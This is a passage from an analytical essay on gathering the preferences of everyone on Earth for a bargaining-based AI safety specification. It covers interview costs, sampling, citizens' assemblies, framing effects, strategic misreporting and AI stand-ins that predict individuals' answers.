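The obvious way to prevent blocking is to require that nearly everyone gains, instead of everyone. If a policy may leave up to one person in a million worse off, Gregg and Jeff can't veto it, even with 7,998 others like them. But the policy may then harm any 8,000 people, not just fanatics, and that is more than the population of Niue. Any such threshold has this problem, because it lets the solver sacrifice as many people as it lets the solver overrule.

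A lower threshold makes the danger much greater. Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly like to hurt the other 49 per cent. In ordinary politics, they would hold back because persecution might start a civil war, but a powerful AI could remove that risk. The random draw in the parliament was meant to prevent this, since a majority that might lose has a reason to compromise.

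Adding up utilities also avoids the need for unanimity, but it is even easier to capture if the solver puts people's utilities on a common scale badly. One method gives everyone's utilities the same variance across the available options. Cederborg considers a person who values one outcome and rates all the others as equally worthless. With m options, this person's favourite stands about √m above the rest after the adjustment, while someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of only 2. The first person can therefore outvote eight billion people of the second kind once √m is greater than 16 billion, or m is greater than about 2.6 × 10²⁰, which is fewer options than 68 independent yes-or-no policy choices produce.

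A threshold is much safer when combined with boundaries. The specification would first rule out violence against anybody, and the solver would then look for a policy that benefits all but one person in a million. Gregg would have the same protection as Ruth but couldn't stop her from gaining. The 8,000 people left out could still lose money, status or a sacred place, so they would need compensation or a right to appeal. They would be represented only in that the solver included their objections in its count, even though the policy went ahead without their agreement.

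## What would it take to collect the preferences of eight billion people?

The solver can only count objections included in its input, so a bargain among everyone would have to begin with interviews. Interviewing every person on Earth for an hour would take eight billion hours and, on rough assumptions, cost about $26 billion, or 1 per cent of global military spending in 2024. That is affordable for a project meant to settle the world's future. It would be harder to reach people who are cut off or afraid to speak, and to find out whether what people tell an interviewer is what they want.

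### An hour each

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't (ITU, 2026). Suppose AI elicitors interview everyone who is online, at $1 of computing per interview, and human interviewers visit everyone else. If a human interviewer costs $60 a day, including travel, and completes six interviews a day, each interview costs $10. The online interviews would cost $6.3 billion and the visits $20 billion, for a total of about $26 billion. The visits would require about 1.3 million interviewers working for a year. If the AI interviews cost $5 each, the total would rise to about $52 billion.

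Governments already run elections and censuses that cover around a billion people. In India's 2024 election, about 642 million of the 968 million registered voters cast ballots over six weeks. Officials set up more than a million polling stations, including one in the mountains of Arunachal Pradesh for a single voter. For its 2020 census, China sent out about seven million census takers to count 1.41 billion people. But a ballot records one choice from a short list, and a census mostly collects facts. The Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, collected preferences from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. They made about 40 million decisions, but they were volunteers, and each decision was only a choice between two outcomes of a car crash.

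Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the nearest thing to a mass interview. In one week of December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. It asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. The largest earlier interview projects that the company found had about 60,000 participants each. Interviewing eight billion people within a year would take about 1,900 times as many interviews a week as Anthropic conducted.

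### Scoring every policy for every person

The solver next needs a utility for each person under each candidate policy. With 1,000 policies, that is eight trillion numbers, or about 32 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

The cost of producing them depends on the method. One method is to have a language model read a summary of Ruth's interview and a description of the policy, about 5,000 tokens (fragments of text) in all, and then give a score. At ten cents per million tokens, the whole table would cost $4 billion. The other method is to turn each interview into a formula once and let ordinary software apply it. If a formula takes 100 arithmetic steps, the table needs 8 × 10¹⁴ steps. A single modern AI chip can do that many in about a second, although moving the data would take longer.

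Dalrymple's random-dictator baseline looks far more expensive, because it pairs each person with every possible dictator, making 6.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs. There is a shortcut if all the imaginary dictators choose from the same menu. The solver then needs only the share of people who would pick each policy. If sₖ is the share that would pick policy k, person i's baseline is

dᵢ = Σₖ sₖ uᵢ(k),

which uses only numbers already in the table. Finding the best lottery is manageable too. The sum of logarithms is a concave function of the lottery's probabilities, so a search can't get stuck on a peak lower than the highest one.

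The world model would be a much bigger job. Before anyone can score a controller for Ruth, the model has to predict how often the power will fail on her street. A policy for the whole world would need predictions about each person's work, health and neighbourhood, and making them would probably take far more effort than the scoring.

Accuracy is also a problem. Dalrymple's restriction on the dictator lets one person's loss rule out a policy. If just one judgement in a billion wrongly records a loss, each policy will face about eight false objections, and probably no policy will pass. A unanimity rule therefore needs elicitors far more reliable than any survey has been.

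### What repetition costs

The texts on the OAA give term lengths from a week to decades. The table shows what each would cost if every term began with a new hour-long interview and a language model scored 1,000 policies.

| Length of term | Time per person per year | Interviews per year | Scoring per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 hours | $1.4 trillion | $208 billion |
| One year | 1 hour | $26 billion | $4 billion |
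| Ten years | 6 minutes | $2.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

A weekly term doesn't require weekly interviews, which would be impractical because few people would spend more than a working week every year talking to an elicitor. The solver could reuse old answers, and elicitors could return only to people whose lives or opinions had changed. But someone like Ruth might fall ill, not report it, and spend years represented by what she wanted when she was healthy.

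Long terms mean collecting preferences less often, but the preferences go out of date. Over ten years, about 1.3 billion people are born and more than 600 million die, so by the end the policy would be based partly on the preferences of people who have died.

### Who would be missing

The 2 billion people offline, a quarter of humanity, are disproportionately in poor countries and rural areas. According to ITU, 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. Internet use is 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in the countryside. The number of people offline fell by about 100 million in the past year, and at that pace it would take two decades to reach zero.

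Telephones could close part of the gap. About 97 per cent of people live within range of at least a 3G network, so a voice-based elicitor could reach many who have never used a website. But in low-income countries only 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, and those who borrow one from a husband or an employer may be reluctant to say much on it.

About 2 billion people are under 15. A twelve-year-old can say a lot about the future she wants, but a parent or guardian would have to speak for an infant. If the solver counted those proxy answers in full, a couple with six small children would supply eight people's preferences.

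There are also about 7,000 living languages, a hundred times as many as Anthropic's interviewer used. The few dozen largest cover most people, and many speakers of small languages also know a bigger one. But people may find it hard to discuss their greatest fears in a language they use mainly for official business, and AI systems tend to be worst at languages with little written text.

Fear may exclude more people than technical obstacles do. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, classed 72 per cent of the world's people as living under autocracies in 2024. Many of them can speak fairly freely about electricity prices. But for a worldwide bargain, interviewers would also have to ask how much power their government should have, and an honest answer could send someone to prison if it leaked. Encryption could hide the answer from the police but not from an official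 standing in the room, and a government could forbid the interviews. Each interview would also need proof that it came from a real person who hadn't already been interviewed.

### What developers have asked the public

Companies and non-profit groups have already asked people how AI should behave, although on a much smaller scale.

| Exercise | People | Where | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | United States | Proposed principles and voted on them |
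| OpenAI's Model Spec study, 2025 | About 1,000 | 19 countries | Ranked AI answers and gave reasons |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 6,000 | 70 countries | Answered questions in seven rounds |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | 80,508 | 159 countries | Talked to an AI interviewer |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 | United States | Answered a survey |
| Eighth Global Dialogue | 1,041 | 64 countries | Discussed how to share wealth from AI |

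Together, these exercises reached at most one person in 57,000.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt to use public opinion in training a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to use Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. Participants wrote over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The researchers turned the results into a constitution, a written list of principles, and trained the model to follow it.

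OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started instead from the Model Spec, the company's existing written rules for its models. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 difficult prompts, and a separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI drew possible rule changes from these disagreements, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

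That is far from a bargain, because participants supplied preferences but OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make. OpenAI didn't ask participants afterward whether its proposals matched what they had meant. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

Recruitment skews most of these exercises in a similar way. OpenAI reported from an earlier round of grants that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that most of the funded teams struggled to recruit anyone across the digital divide. Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees included about 23,000 North Americans and 2,000 people from sub-Saharan Africa, so, allowing for population, a North American was nearly forty times as likely to take part.

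The Global Dialogues, run by the Collective Intelligence Project, come closest to sampling the whole world. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That is encouraging for a plan that needs people to confide in an AI elicitor. But only about 34 per cent trusted the companies behind the chatbots, compared with 55 per cent who trusted the chatbots themselves. In the United States, Anthropic (2026) found that 15 per cent of people trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent who trusted independent experts. If the same companies ran the elicitors, many people might refuse to talk or not accept the result.

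Governments have not offered individuals a direct route either. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. But according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nobody could attend solely in a personal capacity. In the same month, Anthropic invited anyone to send in questions about AI and promised to publish what it did in response (*Inviting hard questions*, 2026), but this gives the people who write in no power over the answer.

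### From an interview to a formula

An elicitor in the OAA has to produce something a solver can calculate with. Suppose Ruth says that her husband must never be without power for long. The elicitor first has to define "power" as supply to one particular address, and "long" according to his ventilator's internal battery, which Ruth may need to look up. It can then write the wish as a rule: whenever the supply stops, it must restart within 60 seconds.

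One of the OAA's critics might then describe a supply that fails for 59 seconds, returns for one second and fails again, all night, and Ruth would add a limit on the number of failures. Language models can already write such rules and invent such cases quickly, and software can confirm that a rule is well formed, but only Ruth can say whether the rule is what she meant.

The bargain also requires a measure of how much she cares about each outcome. The elicitor could use the gambles that define utility, asking whether she would prefer a given outcome for certain or a 50 per cent chance of her best one, then adjusting the chance to narrow the range. Seven such questions measure a utility to within one point in 100. If ten features of a policy matter to her and their effects simply add up, 70 questions are enough and take 35 minutes at half a minute each. If the features interact, there are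 1,024 combinations to rate, which would take about 60 hours.

Features often interact. For example, a home battery is worth a great deal to Ruth if the grid is unreliable and almost nothing if it isn't. A good elicitor would guess which features interact and ask only about those, so most of the values in the table would come from the model's predictions about Ruth.

Some of this already works for large groups. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes asking about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system. The project turned their views into 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70 per cent agreement across the political groups.

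For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also had the people from OpenAI's study rate what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid, on a scale from −10 to 10. Participants could add criteria of their own. The researchers combined these into scores and tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, a given person preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking about 75 per cent of the time.

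Because the scores pooled everyone's values, the lower figure shows how much pooling loses, not how well an elicitor could learn one person's values. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. Neither request made it into the shorter version of the criteria, which kept only highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. Direct representation is supposed to preserve this kind of disagreement.

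### Answers that depend on the question

A formula can match what Ruth said and still be wrong, because people's answers change with the wording of the question. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports survey results on what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services came first with 57 per cent, and cash came last with 10 per cent. But on a question in the same survey about how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people.

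The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56 per cent of the respondents did distrust their government. If that is right, both answers are sincere, and an elicitor could reconcile them by asking why. An elicitor that asked only one question would mislead the solver.

Other shifts are harder to explain away. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that the cautious response would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent of another group chose the same response when told that 400 would die. Safety specifications contain many such choices, and none of them has a neutral wording.

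AI interviewers also influence the answers they collect. Many of Anthropic's interviewees began by saying they wanted to work faster. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some said they really wanted more time with their families. Such follow-up questions may be the greatest advantage of AI interviews, since a questionnaire would have recorded only the first answer. But leading questions can look the same to an outside observer, and Anthropic acknowledges that asking about hopes before fears may have made people dwell on the positive. One student in Japan told the interviewer that the opinion they had just given didn't feel like their own.

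Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side leaned towards that side, both in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5 per cent of people said that talking to AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, and 4.8 per cent said it had made them less certain.

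If one AI model interviews everybody, its bias pushes all the answers the same way, whereas the biases of thousands of human interviewers partly cancel out. A bias that swayed just 1 per cent of people would change 80 million answers. Using models from several rival developers and comparing the results would help, although models trained on similar text may share the same biases.

People's answers also change when they have time to think. At a Stanford-run forum on AI agents, participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but during discussion they became open to it if there were safeguards for privacy and user control. We can reasonably treat the later answer as the better one, but to reach it people need balanced information and others to talk to, which would take much longer than an hour.

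### Reasons to exaggerate, and reasons not to bother

A participant gains almost nothing from making an honest effort. Suppose the right policy is worth $1 million to Ruth, and a careful interview raises its chance of winning by one in eight billion. The expected value of the interview to her is then about a hundredth of a cent. Voters also have little to gain individually, yet hundreds of millions of them turn out, many from a sense of duty. But a vote takes a few minutes of thought, while the interview requires an hour of hard questions about gambles. Even some of OpenAI's recruits wrote "Yes", "+1" or "I like this" when asked for criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues had to remove these entries.

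A person can gain much more by lying. In the earlier example with eight billion people, one false report about W gave Ruth's favourite policy a 10 per cent chance. People wouldn't need to understand the mathematics to do this. Their personal AI assistants could work out which lie would help them most, and a campaign could send the same script to millions of supporters.

If Ruth falsely claims to have a priority connection, the grid operator can catch the lie by checking its records, but nobody can check her claim that a policy is worth 20 to her rather than 60. An elicitor could look for contradictions in her answers, but an assistant could coach her to be consistent.

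The most effective remedy for lying is the threshold that stops Gregg and Jeff from blocking the bargain. If the solver may leave one person in a million worse off, a lone liar gains nothing, although large groups could still coordinate their lies. The threshold would also let the solver pass over an honest person with an unusual need. Any rule that responds strongly to one person's report will reward that person for misreporting, so a designer has to give up some protection against lies or some protection for individuals.

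### Are preferences the right thing to collect?

Some researchers think the interviews would collect the wrong information. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating human values as a ranking of outcomes that an AI should maximise. ARIA cited the paper in its call for proposals when it asked how to overcome the limits of existing methods. Zhi-Xuan also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

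They argue, in part, that a utility leaves out what people mean. Ruth may object to a controller because it is cruel or because it breaks a promise, and a score of 30 records neither reason. They also argue that some values can't be put on one scale. If Ruth is asked how large a risk to her husband she would accept to keep the local hospital open, she may have no answer, and that wouldn't make her irrational. The elicitor would have to invent a number, because the Nash rule can't run without one. People's preferences also depend on the options they have had. A woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely report that she doesn't want schooling.

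Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. A grid controller would then follow the standards of a good grid operator, including duties to patients and limits on its powers, instead of maximising a combination of Ruth's and Colin's scores.

This works well where a role already exists. Engineers, nurses and judges have long-established standards, and nobody had to interview the whole population to write them. It helps less with a system meant to protect the world from uncontrolled AI, because nobody has ever held that job. People would also bring their preferences to the negotiation over standards, so those preferences would still have to be combined. That might be easier, though, because a general rule for grid operators affects fewer personal details than a complete policy does.

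People may also find it easier to agree on choices than on reasons. In the eighth Global Dialogue, 52 per cent preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with a guaranteed income. Jobs led in most regions, but people disagreed sharply about the reasons. Only 10 per cent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 75 per cent of participants in Indonesia. A bargain over preferences could settle on jobs without resolving that dispute, while negotiators who wanted a shared justification might never reach a deal. Mongin would answer that agreement for conflicting reasons is worth little, but this disagreement is mostly about human nature and morals, and neither side's choice depends on expecting the other to lose.

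The criticism applies most strongly to the use of a single number. Elicitors could address much of it by recording reasons, accepting "I can't compare these" as an answer, and letting people state rules as well as scores. Dalrymple's elicitors already collect such rules. But if people can decline to compare options, the solver would need a method that works with incomplete rankings, and Nash's does not.

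### Asking for less

Dalrymple's best defence against the charge of infeasibility is that the OAA doesn't need to know everything people want. He calls the idea behind this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to what is permitted or forbidden). *Safety First*, a post he endorsed that consists mostly of quotations from him, sets it out. The hypothesis is that people can write down a set of understandable features of the future such that humanity will very probably survive if all of them stay close to zero, and that technology within reach can keep them there. By August 2023, Dalrymple was willing to add a handful of limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.

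If the hypothesis is true, one list of protections could cover everyone, including infants, people offline and people whose governments forbid interviews, because almost nobody wants to be poisoned, shot or infected. Elicitors would only have to ask about exceptions. At five minutes per person, that would take 667 million hours, a twelfth of the original figure. Many exceptions wouldn't need a central record. For example, if Ruth's husband needs an operation, he can consent to it at the hospital.

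A reader of *Safety First* thought that even this understated what is possible. Language models have read a great deal of writing about what people like and dislike, so a developer with enough control over an AI to stop it killing everyone could also tell it to avoid anything that a language model predicts people would hate. The reader admitted that such predictions might not hold up if a powerful system searched hard for loopholes, but they could still supply a first draft of the specification without any interviews.

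People who agree that a catastrophe would be terrible still disagree about how much to give up to prevent one. When Anthropic asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44 per cent put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers, and 27 per cent included slowing development. Their most common hope for AI was a cure for diseases such as cancer, which 48 per cent put in their top three. As Dalrymple has acknowledged, a system built on boundaries probably wouldn't provide such a cure. If the system also restricted other AI research to keep the world safe, a patient waiting for a cure would have a serious objection, and a list of protections would leave it out.

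The burden of protection also has to fall on somebody. A policy that ends the danger might close data centres in one country and leave them open in another, or inspect some firms and exempt others. Choosing among such policies requires the detailed preferences that the short interview did not collect.

How much this matters depends on how long the policy runs. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, and they warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Five minutes of questions might be plenty for a few weeks, but the elicitors would need the full hour if the policy ran for decades, because the system's choices about research, trade and energy would shape most people's lives.

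## Would a sample, a delegate or an AI stand-in do as well?

A random sample of about 1,000 people would do nearly as well as all eight billion if the solver only needed to know average opinion. It would fail if every person could veto a policy, because it would almost never include people with rare objections. Delegates can represent rare views in the bargain if people choose them freely, but states tend to leave those views out. AI stand-ins, models that predict what a particular person would say, have improved but remain weakest on unfamiliar questions, and a bargain over advanced AI would raise many of those.

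### What 1,000 people can tell the solver

If n people chosen at random answer a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes will be within about 0.98/√n of the whole population's share 95 per cent of the time. For 1,000 people, that is 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people are about as informative for the whole world as for one city.

Real surveys are less accurate than the formula implies. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for 5,119 Americans, where the formula gives 1.4. That margin doesn't account for any difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't. The response rate was 3 per cent after allowing for everyone who declined to join Pew's panel or later left it.

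A rule that adds up utilities needs only averages, so a good sample is enough for it. Nash's rule also maximises an average, that of the logarithms of people's gains, but it is meant to keep everyone above the baseline too. A solver working from a sample can do that only for the people in it. With a sample of a thousand, it would guarantee each of them at least a thousandth of the most they could gain, eight million times the share a full bargain guarantees, without guaranteeing anything to anyone else.

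Suppose a policy suits almost everybody but would ruin one person in 10,000, which is 800,000 people worldwide. A sample of 1,000 people has a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take a sample of about 30,000.

If a policy harms nobody in a sample of 1,000, the solver can be 95 per cent confident that it harms fewer than 0.3 per cent of all people, but that could still be 24 million. The limit is higher if the solver searched for a policy that suited the sample. With 1,000 policies to choose from, it rises to almost 80 million people. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) connects collective decisions of this kind to learning theory, the mathematics of when a pattern in a sample also holds outside it.

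A sample therefore can't preserve everyone's veto, but it can support a rule that at most one person in a million may lose. If none of ten million randomly chosen people would lose from the chosen policy, the solver could be 95 per cent confident that the policy met that limit. At about $3 an interview, the average if everyone were asked, the sample would cost about $30 million instead of $26 billion. That looks like good value for a designer who has already given up unanimity. However, the solver couldn't identify most of the losers, so it couldn't compensate them unless they came forward.

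Sampling also gives people a reason to take the interview seriously. When Ruth was one of eight billion, careful answers were worth about a hundredth of a cent to her. If she were one of 1,000, and careful answers raised the chance of a policy worth $1 million to her by one in a thousand, they would be worth $1,000. Lies and bribes would also become more profitable, because each person's answers would have more influence.

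Using the median instead of the average can reduce the temptation to lie. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one person thinks an AI's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first person drags the average down from 5 to 4, closer to the score they want. The median is 6 either way, and a sample can estimate a median about as easily as an average. But this works for a single scale, such as a limit on blackouts, and choosing a whole policy involves many scales at once.

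### A lottery for the whole world

A citizens' assembly is a small group, chosen by lot, that hears evidence and discusses it before giving an answer. It is a better fit than a survey for Ammann's aim of finding what people would endorse on reflection.

The first global citizens' assembly met online in 2021, when 100 people spent 68 hours over eleven weeks discussing the climate and ecological crisis. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map, weighted by population, and they fell in 49 countries. China and India had 18 points each, while Haiti, the Bahamas and the Pacific islands had none. Local organisations found four to six candidates near each point, and a second lottery chose one of them.

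The *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) found that the assembly's members closely matched the world's population in age, sex and education. The lottery was less random than planned, because some organisers recruited people they knew. Pandemic rules often prevented organisers from knocking on doors, and one in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street.

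The discussions were less diverse than the members. When recruited, 32 per cent said that climate change was not a global crisis, but climate denial did not feature in the discussions that the evaluators studied. Deep criticism of capitalism was also absent, possibly because of how the experts had framed the evidence. 64 per cent of members needed a translator, and some translators reduced a long story to one sentence. A member from South Asia said that one man gave his own opinions instead of those of the woman he was translating.

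An assembly on AI would have the same problems. Someone who doubted that AI was dangerous might stay silent among people who had just watched experts explain the danger. A private interview with an elicitor could at least record that person's view.

Few decision-makers acted on what the Global Assembly said. In *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies generally found limited impact, and note that no central authority carries out global climate policy. An assembly that supplied a specification to the OAA would have more direct influence if the system's operators agreed to use that specification.

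A second assembly of 105 people discussed food and climate from January to March 2026. According to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the lottery gave everyone a nearly equal chance of selection, with quotas for countries and regions and a slightly larger share for the places most vulnerable to climate change. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that members agreed on 22 calls to action after 14 three-hour sessions. The assembly is meant to be permanent, and DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) mentioned plans for discussions on AI later in the year.

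Even a perfect lottery of 105 people would have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points and a 35 per cent chance of including nobody from a group making up 1 per cent of humanity, or 80 million people. An assembly seems much better suited to drafting boundaries, or to deciding what should be open to negotiation, than to supplying the utilities for a bargain.

### Delegates who speak for a bloc

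States are the most likely delegates, and their effect on minorities depends on where people live. Suppose five states with 100 people each must divide a budget between lowering electricity bills and providing home batteries for patients. Of the 500 people, 300 want all the money spent on lowering bills and 200 want it all spent on batteries. Everyone cares only about the share their cause gets.

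In a direct bargain under Nash's rule, batteries get 40 per cent. In the delegate version, each of the five states sends one delegate, who asks for what the majority at home wants, and the same rule applies to the delegates.

| Where the 200 live | Batteries' share in a direct bargain | Batteries' share with state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 in each of the five states | 40 per cent | Nothing |
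| 100 in each of two states | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 66 or 67 in each of three states | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |

In the first row, all five delegates agree, so the solver has no conflict to resolve. The 200 people don't count as losers, because only the delegates are parties. Patients are a minority of this kind, since every country has some, but they aren't a majority in any.

Having each delegate report the average utility at home instead of the majority's wish wouldn't help the minority. If batteries get a share x, the average in a state with 40 battery supporters is 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, which is highest when x is zero. The minority keeps its 40 per cent only if each state first holds a fair bargain among its own people and has its delegate ask for the result. A designer can require states to do this but would have trouble checking that they did, especially in autocracies.

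Delegates needn't represent territories. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could elect a proportional assembly or give their say to someone they trust, who could pass it on again (liquid democracy). If 10,000 delegates each spoke for 800,000 people, a view held by one person in 10,000 could have its own seat, provided the people who held it found one another. A random assembly of the same size would have a 37 per cent chance of including none of them.

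Organisations could fill some of these seats. A patients' association might represent ventilator users everywhere, and it would know more about power cuts than most of its members do. But if the founding coalition chose which associations to admit, it would be deciding which minorities were represented.

Conitzer and colleagues also discuss letting groups that disagree have separate AI systems. This works well for chatbots, since Ruth and Colin can each use one that suits them. It wouldn't work for a shared electricity grid or for a policy meant to stop anyone in the world from releasing a dangerous AI.

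### Predicting one person at a time

Unlike delegates, AI stand-ins could represent every individual separately. The best-known test is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent each person's responses were over time.

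The researchers gave a language model what each person had told them, except the answers it had to predict, and asked it to answer as that person would. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an earlier version of the study divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Stand-ins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the social survey, and those given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The researchers have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026.

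| Source of the prediction | Survey answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3 per cent |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 per cent |
| Interview | 69.4 per cent |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 per cent |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5 per cent |

Demographic facts were almost useless for predicting an individual, while interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the remaining gap. The interviews could also be much shorter, since deleting a random 80 per cent of each transcript lowered the match only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Stand-ins like these still depend on asking people, but one conversation could be used to answer many later questions, which would be very useful if the bargain had to start again every year.

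The stand-ins predicted people's choices poorly in the games, the part of the study most like a bargain. In these games, people decided whether to share money, trust a partner or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The models tended to choose whatever earned the most money, while real people were less calculating.

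### Questions nobody has asked before

The largest test outside familiar surveys was much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins, or digital twins, from Americans' answers to over 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared 164 measured outcomes with the twins' answers.

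The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Personas built from only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra questions helped distinguish one person from another, but the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers was only 0.20.

The twins weren't much better at estimating averages. Their mean answer typically differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would have a similar error. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because they share the same bias, so 1,000 real people would estimate average opinion much better than eight billion such twins. In Park and colleagues' newer test, the typical difference was 0.16 standard deviations, which by the same calculation matches a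 survey of about 40 people.

Peng and colleagues' twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or political views far from the centre. The twins' answers showed more comfort with hiring algorithms than people's did, and less concern about targeted advertising. A solver that relied on them to negotiate limits on AI would start out biased towards accepting AI. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so unusual preferences would tend to disappear.

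Park and colleagues checked their own data for several of these faults. When they used interviews, surveys and the newer model, accuracy differed by less than three points across education and income levels, which was no more than people's own consistency varied. But everyone in their study was American and spoke to the interviewer in English, so it can't show how well a stand-in would represent a farmer in Chad.

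The two studies probably disagree largely because they asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues tested mostly opinions about politics, religion and family. They removed survey questions that duplicated the interview's, but the transcripts still contained the answers to about a tenth of the remaining questions and evidence for inferring the answers to about four tenths. Peng and colleagues asked questions that the twins had less information to answer. Trying other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't change their conclusion.

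Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study for the polling firm Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Both sides have an interest in the result, since a polling firm has reason to defend human respondents and three of Park's team founded a company that develops simulations. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn the answers to familiar questions from its training data.

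A model can also be accurate overall and still fail to represent someone. One that always answered "no" when a survey asked whether anyone at home depended on a ventilator would be right about nearly every household but wrong about Ruth's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in predictions of personality. Many models achieved low average error by staying close to the population's typical values, and only a few combinations of model and trait showed clear signs of predicting individuals. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise argues that adding detail to a persona does not make it faithful to the individual.

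### Agents that bargain for their owners

An AI agent could also negotiate for its owner instead of just supplying answers to a central solver. Seb Krier proposed this in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay published by the Cosmos Institute. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that people can settle conflicts efficiently by bargaining if the bargaining itself costs little. Krier expects AI agents to make it very cheap, turning $10,000 of legal work into pennies of computing. In one of his examples, an insurer offers a customer a lower premium if the customer's agent discourages them from buying sugary food.

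One reader of the essay asked who would enforce all these contracts, and expected the rich to have better agents. Krier responds to the worry about inequality by pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but the same might not be true of agents that get better with more computing. Another reader noted that the effort something takes is sometimes a useful signal. When AI lets everyone send a hundred job applications, an application is weaker evidence that the applicant wants the job.

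Making bargaining easier also doesn't remove the veto. Two neighbours can settle a noise dispute because no one else has to agree, but a policy for the whole world affects everybody. If it needed everyone's consent, Gregg's agent could refuse as firmly as Gregg could, with less effort on his part.

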